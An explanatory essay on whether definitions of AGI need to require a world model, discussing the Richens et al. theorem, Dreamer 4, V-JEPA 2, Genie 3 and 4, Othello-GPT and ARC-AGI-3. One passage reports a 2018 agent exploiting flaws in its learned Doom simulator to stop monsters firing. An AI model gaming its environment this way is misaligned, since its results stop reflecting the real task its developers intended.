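Definitions of AGI usually describe what a system can do, not how it should be built. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* notes that they generally concern intelligence in the abstract rather than the specific algorithms that should produce it. Chen and his co-authors, who argue that AGI has already arrived, explicitly take this view. According to Johnson, they say general intelligence need not follow the human model, because the brain is only one kind of cognitive architecture.

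Most people define a clock as a device that tells the time, whether it has a pendulum, a quartz crystal or a tank of dripping water. A definition that required a pendulum would have excluded the first quartz clock, although it kept better time. Similarly, if a machine could do everything an educated person can do, it would be odd to refuse to call it AGI just because nobody could find a world model inside it.

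A requirement that AGI contain a particular mechanism, such as a world model, would also be hard to check. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that outside researchers often can't see a leading model's weights or internal activity. They were writing about tests of reasoning, but the same obstacle would face anyone trying to certify that a commercial system contained a world model. Even finding one might tell them little. *Beyond World Models* (2025) argues that internal representations of this kind are an advance on surface patterns but do not amount to human-level understanding.

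Nwadike and colleagues argue that reasoning does not require a world model. They define reasoning as a search for a chain of intermediate concepts that connects the concepts in a question to those in an answer. In their view, people who require a world model confuse the information a system has with the computation it performs. Mathematics, formal logic and many puzzles are closed worlds with explicit rules, so a system can reason about them without having seen or touched anything. They add that systems can learn a good deal about the physical world through language.

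This reply is sound, but it covers less than the mechanism complaint does. AGI includes more than reasoning, and Nwadike and colleagues accept that world models are often critical for systems that act in the physical world. Their examples also work only if "world model" means a model of the physical world, because a chess program that computes what could follow a queen move is running a model forward too, even though its world has only 64 squares. Not all reasoning looks like simulation, though, since each step in a proof is a statement that follows from earlier ones and doesn't have to describe what happens next.

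In a public argument in December 2025, Demis Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder, Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he claims that the brain is general because it could in principle learn anything computable. If that is what makes a system general, a definition of AGI does not need to list world modelling, because a general system could learn it.

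However, a system that is able to learn something may not have learned it yet, just as a newborn baby could in principle learn to fly a plane but can't fly one now. If a laboratory announced that its system was general in Hassabis's sense, people would still have to test what the system could predict today. Hassabis and LeCun also disagree less about actual machines than about the word "general". Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January both said large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis called the systems of the time "nowhere near" it.

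The mechanism complaint therefore fails as an objection to the definitions, though its supporters may still be right that nobody will build an AGI without a world model. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* presents world models as a promising foundation for AGI. LeCun thinks giving machines an intuitive grasp of physics may take fundamental advances, while Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to be enough. These are predictions about how people will build an AGI, and they don't affect what the term means. If the tasks in a definition turned out to require a world model, the definition would already require one indirectly.

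### What a human-level simulator would add

The complaint that definitions set the bar at human level is harder to answer, because Hendrycks and colleagues say they are defining human-level AI. Speed is one of their ten abilities, but a system earns each of the ten points for speed by matching the average well-educated adult and gets nothing extra for being faster. The speed tasks include reading, doing sums and reacting to a signal, but none measures how quickly a system predicts the results of its actions. A system that simulated possible futures a million times faster than a person could therefore get the same 100% score as one that did so at a human pace.

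Suppose a bridge engineer can think through 20 designs in a morning. An AGI that only matched her would help about as much as hiring another engineer. Vinge's argument depends on a machine that can think through 20,000 in that time and correctly predict which would stand.

Other definitions don't require fast simulation either. Legg and Hutter's scale has no human ceiling, but their formula measures the rewards an agent collects, not how long it takes to choose each action. Chollet's definition also leaves out speed. OpenAI's charter requires a system to outperform people at most valuable work, which it might do by knowing more or by making fewer careless mistakes. The top level of Morris and colleagues requires a system to outperform everyone, but the system need not simulate faster to do so. SAI comes closest, because it is superhuman by definition and fast simulation is a good way to learn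 quickly, but a system can also learn quickly by making better use of examples.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that the human level has no fixed reference point, since people differ in education, culture and the tools they can use. Tools make an especially large difference to simulation. An engineer may test 20 designs in a morning with a pencil, or thousands with good software. If an AGI had to match the engineer with software, it would need fast simulation too. But this stricter standard would still not support Vinge's argument, because people already have the software, and progress already happens at the pace it allows.

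The complaint that the definitions set the bar at human level therefore still holds, but it applies to arguments that go directly from the arrival of AGI to Vinge's Singularity. Those arguments need the further premise that the AGI would simulate the world much faster than people do, or would soon lead to a system that could. The definitions themselves are not at fault, since they are supposed to describe human-level AI.

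Developers might make this premise true by speeding the AGI up or copying it, if they could afford to. But the gain would also depend on which parts of the system are slow. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 was much faster than people at reading, writing and mathematics but slower at some tasks that involved images, sound or using a computer. If the first AGI had the same strengths and weaknesses at a higher level, it could work through hypotheticals about a proof or a program very quickly but picture the inside of a factory no faster than the people who work there.

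## Whether a general agent must have a world model

In his 1991 essay "Intelligence without representation", the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model. A robot can find out whether a door is open by looking at it, without consulting a stored picture that may be out of date. Brooks thought that all intelligent behaviour could emerge from agents that keep sensing and acting and never learn a model of their surroundings. If he was right, a system could meet a definition of AGI without a world model.

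In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove, for a simple kind of environment, that any agent competent at enough goals has learned a world model, whatever its designers intended. This applies even to *model-free* agents, which learn what to do without explicitly learning to predict what will happen, and which they acknowledge can now handle a wide range of tasks. If the result holds for real machines, a definition of AGI need not list a world model, because any system that met the definition would have one.

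### The regulator theorem

The idea that success requires a model is older than Brooks's essay. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps something within limits, as a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C.

Conant and Ashby proved less than their title states. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the proof covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. Richens and colleagues object to what Conant and Ashby count as a model. Under the theorem's assumptions, a good regulator always responds to the same state with the same action. This consistent response is the "model", so even a regulator that did the same thing in every state would qualify.

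Virgo and colleagues prove a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator. Whenever an agent can keep itself or its surroundings within given limits indefinitely, an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs about its environment that change with each new input. But the observer supplies part of this model, and the model may be trivial. This is how they explain the many simple artificial creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model. Because even these creatures have a model in this sense, the theorem doesn't show whether an AGI would need a useful one.

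### Environments, goals and agents

Richens and colleagues describe an environment as a list of states and actions. If the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the environment moves to state *s*′ with some probability *P*. They require more than an interpretation, and define a world model as an estimate of *P*, with limited error, for every combination of state, action and outcome. Anyone who has these estimates can predict the results of a long plan by working through it one step at a time.

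The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The probabilities never change, and the agent always sees which state it is in.

A goal is to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step, or eventually. Goals can be combined in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions, or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The *depth* of a goal, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

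An agent is anything that chooses an action when given a goal and the history so far. Its *failure rate*, *δ*, is the largest fraction by which its chance of success may fall short of the best possible agent's. If the best possible agent would succeed at some goal 80% of the time, an agent with *δ* = 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time. It must meet this standard for every goal up to depth *n*. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent learned or what is inside it.

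Their first theorem is that anyone who can watch such an agent choose can calculate an estimate *P̂* of each probability, with an error of at most

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

The guaranteed error shrinks as the agent gets more reliable or can handle longer goals.

### Reading the model off the agent's choices

The proof works by offering the agent either-or goals. Suppose a sticky door opens on 30% of pushes, and an observer wants to find out whether this figure is implicit in what a robot does. The observer gives the robot a choice of two ways to succeed:

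- Turn left first, then push the closed door 25 times and have it open at most *k* times.
- Turn right first, then push the closed door 25 times and have it open more than *k* times.

The robot's later actions can't change how often the door opens, so its first turn is a bet on that number. When *k* is 0, the better bet is "more than *k*". As the observer raises *k*, the robot must eventually switch to "at most *k*". A perfect robot switches when *k* reaches 7, because the probability that the door opens at most six times is only 34%, but the probability that it opens at most seven times is 51%. Dividing 7 by 25 gives an estimate of 0.28 for the door's chance of opening, close to the true 0.30.

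A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 may choose the worse bet when the two are nearly equal, so it might not switch until *k* is 8, which gives an estimate of 0.32. It couldn't switch at 6, because it would then be accepting a 34% chance of success when 66% was available.

These goals have a depth of 51, with one sub-goal for the first turn and two for each push. At that depth and failure rate, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.097 for the sticky door. The actual error is at most 0.02. The guarantee is looser because the proof uses an inequality that holds for any probability distribution.

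The error is guaranteed to be at most about 0.105 for an event with a probability of 0.5, and about 0.021 for one with a probability of 0.01. The second limit is about twice the probability, so the estimate could be zero or about three times the true value. If a door opens on fewer than about 2.7% of pushes, it will probably not open in 25 pushes, so a perfect robot would make the same bets whether the true figure was 2% or zero. To guarantee an error of at most 0.005 for an event with a probability of 0.01, the agent would have to handle goals with about 880 sub-goals.

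Richens and colleagues accept that an agent need not learn such rare events. This matters if people want to use the agent's model in place of real trials, because an engineer would want a simulation to show that a bridge would collapse in one storm out of a thousand.

### Short-term and narrow agents

A second theorem covers agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Even if such an agent is perfect, we can't infer from its choices how likely its actions are to produce those outcomes. Suppose all the buttons on a vending machine have the same chance of releasing a bar of chocolate. Every button is then a best choice, whether that chance is 1% or 99%, so the agent can choose perfectly without knowing the chance. An agent therefore needs a world model only when its goals take several steps.

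Narrow agents also need less of a world model. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that the best policy for a single reward contains only part of the information about the environment. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026), an agent that is good at achieving a limited set of intentions has a *partial* world model, which covers only the actions those intentions call for.

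Brooks's view therefore still holds for many machines. A robot that only follows walls can sense the wall directly instead of storing a model of it. Within its assumptions, the first theorem rules out extending his view to agents that pursue many long goals.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tried out their method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five outcomes. They trained agents on records of random movement, from 500 steps to 10,000, with ten agents for each amount. They then used a simplified version of the method to recover a world model from each agent's choices. The average errors were as follows:

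| Training steps | Goals of depth 10 | Goals of depth 50 | Goals of depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered fairly accurate models. The error was lower for agents that could handle longer goals, and it fell at about the rate the theorem would suggest.

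Increasing the goal depth beyond 50 made little difference. The remaining error probably came from the agents' limited experience. Their 10,000 random steps covered 100 state-action pairs, so they tried each pair about 100 times. An estimate of a 0.2 probability from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03.

The experiment doesn't test Brooks's claim, however, because each agent learned an explicit model from its training steps and planned with it. The method had no access to that model, so the results show that an outsider can recover a model from an agent's choices alone. Only the proof supports the claim that an agent built without a model would develop one.

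### Random choices and hidden states

The original proof assumes that the agent never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption for failure rates below one half. The rate must be below one half because an agent that tossed a coin over every either-or goal would succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing. Randomness also weakens the guarantee. With the same depth of 51 and failure rate of 0.1, the guaranteed maximum error for an event with a probability of 0.5 rises from about 0.105 to 0.19.

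Cifuentes also shows that the agent can be less general. An agent that doesn't act at random only needs to be good at goals with two alternatives, such as having the door open three times in a row or stay shut ten times in a row. The error then shrinks faster as goals get longer.

Hidden states are a harder problem, and real agents rarely see everything that matters. Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that can't see which state they are in, but only if their goals refer to the true states. The best agent then makes its first choice, acts at random afterward, and may achieve its goal without being able to tell. Acting at random is good enough only because the goals have no deadlines. The theorem fails if the goals refer to what the agent can observe. For example, if every state looks the same, the best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody could recover them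 from it.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) deals with this more realistic case by having agents bet on what they will observe after a given series of actions. Even perfect bets show only whether each event is more likely than not. A forecaster who may say only "rain" or "no rain" will say "rain" whether the chance is 60% or 90%. To estimate the probability, a tester must have the agent choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with different odds. For example, the tester could ask whether the forecaster would rather win a prize if it rains or have a ticket with a 70% chance of winning it. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and perfect choices, the typical error is at most 0.05.

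Agents of this kind also need memory. If two histories lead to the same current observation but require opposite bets, an agent that can't tell the histories apart must lose some of the bets.

Nayebi assumes that the agent does well on average rather than on every goal, which is closer to how people test machines. But an agent that does well on average can still fail badly in one part of the world. When the agent sees every state and falls short by 10% on average, Nayebi's bound on the average error never drops below 0.1, however long the goals are. Under the stricter assumption of Richens and colleagues, longer goals can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero. Nayebi adds that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish states its goals never test. An AGI would therefore need a model only as broad as the tests in the definition of AGI.

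Even a perfect model of this kind gives only the chance of each outcome after each action, not what would have happened in the same case after a different action. Suppose the recovery rate is 50% both with a drug and without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save some patients and kill as many others, and a doctor can't tell which from the two rates. Vinge's what-ifs are mostly about what to do next, so this limitation matters less to his argument than to questions of blame.

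### Does the theorem cover a human-level agent?

The failure rate compares an agent with the best possible one, whereas most definitions of AGI compare it with people. Nobody knows how close people come to the best possible performance on long goals, and small shortfalls add up. Suppose, as an illustration, that each sub-goal costs an agent 1% of the best possible agent's chance of success. The guarantee for an event with a probability of 0.5 would then be:

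| Depth of goal | Failure rate | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 51 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 101 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| 201 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| 501 | 0.99 | 0.39 |

For this agent, the theorem's upper bound on the world model's error falls as goals get longer, up to about a hundred sub-goals, then rises because the agent fails more often. The bound never drops below about 0.12, although the agent's world model might be excellent.

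How much the theorem helps also depends on the definition of AGI. It applies fairly well to the definition in OpenAI's charter, because much valuable work consists of projects with many steps. It applies less well to the AGI Score, since many of its tasks take only a few steps. With five sub-goals and a failure rate of 0.1, the theorem guarantees only that the error is at most 0.37, a nearly useless guarantee. A system could do well on such short tasks by using rules of thumb, with little knowledge of the underlying probabilities.

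The theorem also assumes fixed probabilities, but real environments change. Doors rust, and people alter their behaviour once they know how a machine will respond. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to a workplace or a market. Richens and colleagues expect more realistic environments to place stronger demands on an agent, but they have not proved it.

The case for leaving world models out of a definition of AGI is therefore good but incomplete. If a definition requires success at long and varied goals, the theorem makes it unlikely that a system could qualify without knowing a great deal about how its world works. It is safer to test prediction directly when the definition is built from short tasks.

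### Encoding a model and running one

Richens and colleagues prove that a capable agent's choices contain the information in a world model. They note that they have not proved the agent uses this information, for planning or anything else.

A book could in principle list the best action for every goal and every possible history. A person who followed it would be a perfect agent, and an observer could recover the probabilities from the actions it lists. But the person couldn't look up what would happen if she pushed a door, because the book lists only actions.

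*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) similarly distinguishes a policy, which predicts which action to take in a given situation, from a *forward dynamics model*, which predicts what will follow from a given action. A policy may implicitly contain a model, but that model must be turned into explicit predictions before anyone can run it forward.

The method in the proof turns a policy into predictions, so a developer could use it to build a simulator from a capable agent. In the experiment's small environment, this meant estimating at most 2,000 probabilities. But a world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states, and the method needs separate questions for every combination of state, action and outcome. Richens and colleagues leave more scalable methods to future work.

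Even a model that the agent can run need not be fast. The theorem sets no limit on how long the agent may take to choose, and a goal that must be achieved "eventually" has no deadline. An agent could satisfy every condition of the theorem while working through possible futures more slowly than a person. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a general agent can simulate the world quickly, as Vinge's argument requires.

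Richens and colleagues also give a reason to doubt a very rapid Singularity. If an agent needs an accurate world model to pursue many long goals, it can't be reliably general in a field where nobody can learn such a model in advance. It would have to learn by acting in the world, and they note that the speed of that interaction limits how fast it can learn.

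## How well AI systems simulate the world

The theorem of Richens and colleagues concerns the information in an agent's choices. Whether real systems simulate the world accurately and quickly is a matter for experiment, and the answer depends on what kind of system people mean by "world model". Four kinds are common:

| Kind of system | What it takes in | What it puts out | Example | Newest version |
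|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned simulator for practice | Recent images and an action | The next image in compressed form, and the likely reward | Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 | Dreamer 4 (September 2025) |
| Abstract predictor | Images and an action | A numerical summary of the next image | Meta's V-JEPA 2 | V-JEPA 2.1 (March 2026) |
| Interactive video generator | A written description and a user's inputs | Video, one frame at a time | Google DeepMind's Genie 3 | Genie 4 (October 2026) |
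| Language model | Text, often with images | Text | OpenAI's GPT models | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* calls a world model *explicit* if someone can run it forward on its own, and *implicit* if its predictive knowledge is mixed in with everything else the system has learned. Language models are the clearest example of an implicit world model.

### Practising inside a learned game

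Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and make tools from them. The training had three stages:

1. The system learned to compress each frame of video and to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions.
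2. It learned to imitate the human players and to predict when a task would be complete.
3. It practised inside its own predictions. The part that chooses actions played on from moments in the recordings, and training made an action more likely if it led to more predicted reward than expected.

Dreamer 4 never played the real game before the test, which was to find a diamond. Experienced players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to find one. In 1,000 one-hour episodes, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe over 90% of the time, made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, and found diamonds 0.7% of the time. Another agent, which was built on Google's vision-language model Gemma 3 and only imitated players, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. Among agents built on the same world model, those that had practised succeeded more often and worked faster.

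*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that an earlier Dreamer learned to find diamonds in Minecraft by playing the actual game, within 100 million steps. At 20 steps a second, that is about 58 days of play. Mistakes made during that time are harmless in a game, but a half-trained robot could do a lot of damage.

To check the world model, a human player tried 16 tasks inside it, such as digging a pit, building a wall and riding a boat. The player completed 14 of them, compared with five in Oasis, the best of the earlier Minecraft models tested. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to fill in a large structure that the player had never built. Such a structure could plausibly appear in Minecraft, but placing those few blocks wouldn't produce it.

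Dreamer 4 bases its simulation of Minecraft on only the last 9.6 seconds of play, so a player who looks away from a house for longer may see a different one when they turn back. Items in the player's inventory sometimes change by themselves. The model also runs barely faster than the game, producing 21 frames a second on one high-end chip, compared with Minecraft's 20. Developers can run many copies at once to give an agent more practice, but each copy still takes about an hour to simulate an hour of play.

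An agent that practises inside a model can also learn to exploit the model's mistakes. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a learned version of the game *Doom*. It found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, but this didn't work in the real game. Hafner and colleagues penalise Dreamer 4 for straying too far from the way people played. This keeps the practice in situations where the model's predictions are most reliable, but inventing something requires predictions about things nobody has done yet.

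### Predicting a summary instead of a picture

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, applied LeCun's Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture to video. They trained a system to predict a numerical summary of hidden parts of each video instead of the pixels. The system also learns how to produce the summaries. Zhu points out that a system could predict perfectly by giving every image the same summary, but the summaries would then contain no information about the images. V-JEPA 2 avoids this by comparing its predictions with the output of a slowly changing copy of its summariser.

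The system learned from over a million hours of internet video. Most such video has no record of the actions that caused the next frame, so Assran and colleagues then trained a second part on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video that came with a record of the arm's movements. This part predicts how the summary will change after a given movement.

To use it, a person gives the robot a photograph of the desired result. The software generates 800 candidate movements, predicts the outcome of each, and keeps those whose predicted summaries are closest to the photograph's summary. It then generates new candidates near the best ones and evaluates them the same way, for ten rounds in all. The arm makes the best movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the process starts again.

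Assran and colleagues tried this on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data, with ten trials of each task in each laboratory. The arms picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. The success rates for Octo, a robot model trained by imitation, were 15% and 10%. Ten trials is a small sample, and the results are not entirely consistent, since the arms succeeded in only 25% of separate trials that just required grasping the box. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) reports a further gain of 20 percentage points in grasping.

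These experiments also show that a model's speed depends heavily on what it leaves out. Cosmos, an Nvidia model that predicts video, took four minutes to choose each movement, although it considered only 80 candidates in each of ten rounds. V-JEPA 2 considered ten times as many in 16 seconds, which is about 150 times faster per candidate, and its predictions led to better movements.

Each V-JEPA 2 prediction took about two milliseconds on one graphics card and covered the kind of movement that takes a quarter of a second in the training videos, so the model ran more than 100 times faster than real time. But the robot had to compare 8,000 predictions before each movement, so it stood still for 16 seconds while choosing one. Vinge's argument depends on how fast a system makes decisions, rather than how fast it runs a simulation.

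Planning further ahead makes the search much larger. With ten possible movements at each step, there are 100,000 five-step plans and a billion billion eighteen-step plans. The robot arm took eighteen steps to pick up an object and place it. Errors also build up when the model predicts from its own predictions. Assran and colleagues got around both problems by showing the robot photographs of two intermediate stages, so people had already done part of the planning. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

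Learning to predict can help a robot even if it never simulates anything while it works. Zhu describes Fast-WAM, a system that learned to predict both future video and its own actions. It can choose actions without generating the predicted video, and does about as well as systems that generate both. The benefit may come mostly from what the system learns about the world in training. If so, a robot's skill is weak evidence that it simulates the outcomes of possible actions.

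### Worlds made of video

Genie 3 turns a written description into a scene that a user can explore at 24 frames a second. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) explain that the system generates each frame from the description, the earlier frames and the user's latest input, without storing a three-dimensional map, so small errors tend to accumulate. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say its worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes and its visual memory goes back as far as one minute.

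Users can also type in events, such as a change in the weather, and Parker-Holder and Fruchter suggest that such "what if" scenarios could prepare AI agents for the unexpected. They placed SIMA, DeepMind's agent for virtual worlds, in several generated scenes and gave it goals to reach, to test whether SIMA and Genie could work together. Unlike Hafner and colleagues' work on Dreamer 4, this test did not measure whether practice in generated worlds made the agent better at anything outside them.

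Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on October 27, 2026. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* reports that it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double its predecessor's limit. This seems to conflict with the "several minutes" that Parker-Holder and Fruchter claimed for Genie 3, unless the doubling refers to Genie 3's one-minute memory. A Gemini language model plans the steps of a scene and checks frames. In a robotics experiment described in The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*, a language model also broke tasks into steps for Genie 4 to simulate. Details can still drift in longer scenes.

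A realistic video may still be wrong about what would happen. For example, a generator could produce equally realistic videos of a bridge surviving a storm and of the same bridge collapsing. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 physical experiments, such as collisions and flowing liquids. They gave video models the beginning of each film and compared the models' continuations with what really happened. The best model scored 29.5% on a scale where a second real take of the same experiment scores 100%. Models that produced more realistic video did not reproduce the physics more accurately.

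In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang and colleagues (2024) trained video models on simulations of simple shapes moving according to known physical laws. The models were nearly perfect on cases like those in training but failed on speeds and sizes outside that range, apparently because they copied the most similar example they had seen. Models trained on balls of one colour and squares of another turned a ball into a square when it had the squares' colour.

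Both studies tested models older than Genie 3, and newer ones probably score higher. But better scores on familiar scenes would not answer Kang and colleagues' objection, because a model that copies the most similar training example also improves with more examples.

### Tests of intuitive physics

Psychologists test whether babies understand physics by showing them something impossible, such as a toy that vanishes behind a screen, and timing how long they stare. Researchers can test a predictive model in a similar way, by showing it two nearly identical videos, one possible and one impossible, and checking which departs further from its predictions.

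Garrido and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. The first V-JEPA picked out the impossible video 98% of the time on IntPhys, a benchmark of simple computer-generated scenes. Models that predicted pixels, and language models that answered questions about the videos, did little better than chance.

That success did not carry over to IntPhys 2, the benchmark used in the AGI Score's video task. IntPhys 2 uses more varied and cluttered scenes to test whether models predict that objects will persist, keep their properties, move along continuous paths and not pass through each other. In 2025, even the best models scored barely above chance, while people are nearly perfect. If the models had learned that objects persist, a busier background should not have hurt their scores so much.

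Another 2025 benchmark, Minimal Video Pairs, guards against lucky guesses and shortcuts by pairing almost identical videos for which the same question has different answers. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both videos, so random guessing scores 25%. People score about 93%. Assran and colleagues combined V-JEPA 2 with a language model and reached 44.5%, then a record for systems of that size.

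Predicting people is harder still. V-JEPA 2 was tested on predicting what people in cooking videos would do one second later. The right action was among its top five predictions about 40% of the time, and less often for actions further ahead. V-JEPA 2.1 raised the figure by only about one percentage point. Some wrong predictions were plausible, since a cook at a dirty sink might turn on the water or start wiping the wall.

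### Models hidden in language models

In the Othello experiment that Spiegel discusses, Li and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on about 20 million sequences of random legal moves. It learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of about 0.01%, though nobody had told it the rules or that there was a board. The researchers then trained small separate networks, called probes, to identify from its internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong about 2% of the time.

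A probe can find information that a model never uses, so Li and colleagues also changed the model's internal activity to flip a piece in its representation of the board. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was using this representation to choose moves. The theorem about general agents cannot show that any agent uses its representation in this way.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models nearly always gave legal directions to the destination. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that those directions implied, it contained streets that do not exist, some of them passing over other streets.

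The flaws mattered once a ride departed from its planned route. When the researchers forced a detour at about one step in a hundred, the share of valid routes from one model fell from nearly 100% to around two-thirds. Models trained on random routes instead of efficient ones did better, probably because their training data showed what happens after a wrong turn. Handling detours matters for simulation because "what if" questions are usually about actions nobody has taken.

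In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a model on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and looked for a formula that fitted its predictions. The formula they found was not Newton's law of gravity, and it differed from one set of solar systems to another.

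Good predictions of an undisturbed system are poor evidence that a model could help to design anything. A model that predicts the ordinary orbits of planets could tell an astronomer where Mars will be next month, but an engineer who wants to send a spacecraft there also needs to know what happens when a rocket fires, and those orbits contain no examples of that.

Commercial language models have read physics textbooks and can state Newton's law, so they won't necessarily make the same mistake. Developers also train some of them on records of actions and their results. Zhu cites WebDreamer, which uses a language model to predict what a web page will do after a click, so an agent can compare several clicks before making one. But he warns that ordinary language training does not guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar interventions or over long periods.

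### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well an AI copes with an environment it has never seen. ARC Prize released it in March 2026 as a set of turn-based games on a coloured grid, without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, work out the goal, and reach it. Scores depend on how many actions the AI takes compared with people, who can solve every game, so random trial and error earns very little.

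At the release, the best of the leading models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. On September 3, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because each used a different *harness*, the software that shows a model the game and carries out its moves. ARC Prize got the lower score with the standard harness it uses to compare models from different companies, and the higher one with a harness that includes OpenAI's own features for context management, or choosing what to keep in the model's input as the record of a game grows.

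ARC Prize tested the same model on the same day, so the 37-point gap between the two scores does not reflect progress over time. It suggests that much of what Astra lacked on the standard harness was a good way to keep what it had learned. A player who discovers that red tiles open doors and then loses the note has to discover it again, and is penalized for the extra moves. The 62.7% score is the better one for comparing models, while the 99.9% score shows that a complete AI system can learn the rules of such games.

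A system could hardly win unfamiliar games in so few moves without learning how its actions change the board, so the scores are good evidence that Astra has a world model in the broad sense. They are better evidence than Othello-GPT's legal moves, because Astra had only minutes of experience with each game, while Othello-GPT trained on millions of examples. The scores don't show what form Astra's world model takes or whether Astra uses it to simulate and compare plans.

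The games are also unusually easy to model, because each has a few rules that a person can pick up in minutes and the screen immediately shows the result of every action. Physical scenes are harder to model. Their rules are familiar even to toddlers, but the scenes are cluttered and much of what matters is out of sight. A near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore doesn't show how well the same model would do on IntPhys 2.

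The ARC-AGI-3 score counts moves, so it also doesn't measure how fast a system thinks. A model could deliberate for an hour before each move and get the same score. The benchmark rewards replacing trials with thought, which Vinge's argument requires, but his argument also requires the thought to be faster than the trials.

### "What if" questions about technology

Vinge's argument needs accurate answers to questions about technology, faster than anyone could get them by trying. The systems in this section answer rather different questions:

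| System | A "what if" it can answer | How far it can look | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer 4 | What if the player presses these keys? | Remembers 9.6 seconds | About the same as the game |
| V-JEPA 2 | What if the arm moves left? | A fraction of a second at a time | Over 100 times real time for each prediction, but 16 seconds for each choice |
| Genie 4 | What if it starts to snow? | Up to two minutes | Real time |
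| Language models | What if the bridge had a thinner deck? | No fixed limit | Usually seconds or minutes |

Language models are the only AI systems that can answer questions about technology in general, and they usually answer faster than anyone could build a bridge. They are weaker on accuracy. A fluent answer about a thinner bridge deck may be wrong, so someone still has to check it.

In software, where Vinge's argument is strongest, the computer can check an answer by running the program, often without any learned world model. For bridges and aircraft, a language model can set up and interpret a conventional simulation based on equations that engineers have already tested. The human researcher would then no longer slow the process, but the simulation itself would be no faster or more accurate than it is today.

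Learned simulators can be both fast and accurate if the question is narrow and the records are good. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which Lam and colleagues described in 2023, produces a ten-day weather forecast in under a minute, and it beat the leading conventional system on most measures. It was trained on nearly forty years of global weather data. No comparable record exists for a system that hasn't been built, such as a new type of reactor.

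*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing. A model that has watched a lot of street video could learn that open umbrellas go with rain. It would then predict the weather quite well from a street full of umbrellas, but it would be badly wrong about how handing out umbrellas would affect a drought. Inventors ask about the effects of doing something, often something that no record contains.

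The evidence against current world models is strongest in unfamiliar conditions. The taxi models failed after forced detours, Kang and colleagues' video models failed at unfamiliar speeds, and Dreamer 4 stays close to what people have already done. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are the best evidence on the other side, because the system learned rules it had never seen. But it learned them by playing games in which it could try moves freely and see the results at once. A system could learn the rules of a new kind of reactor this way only after someone had built one.
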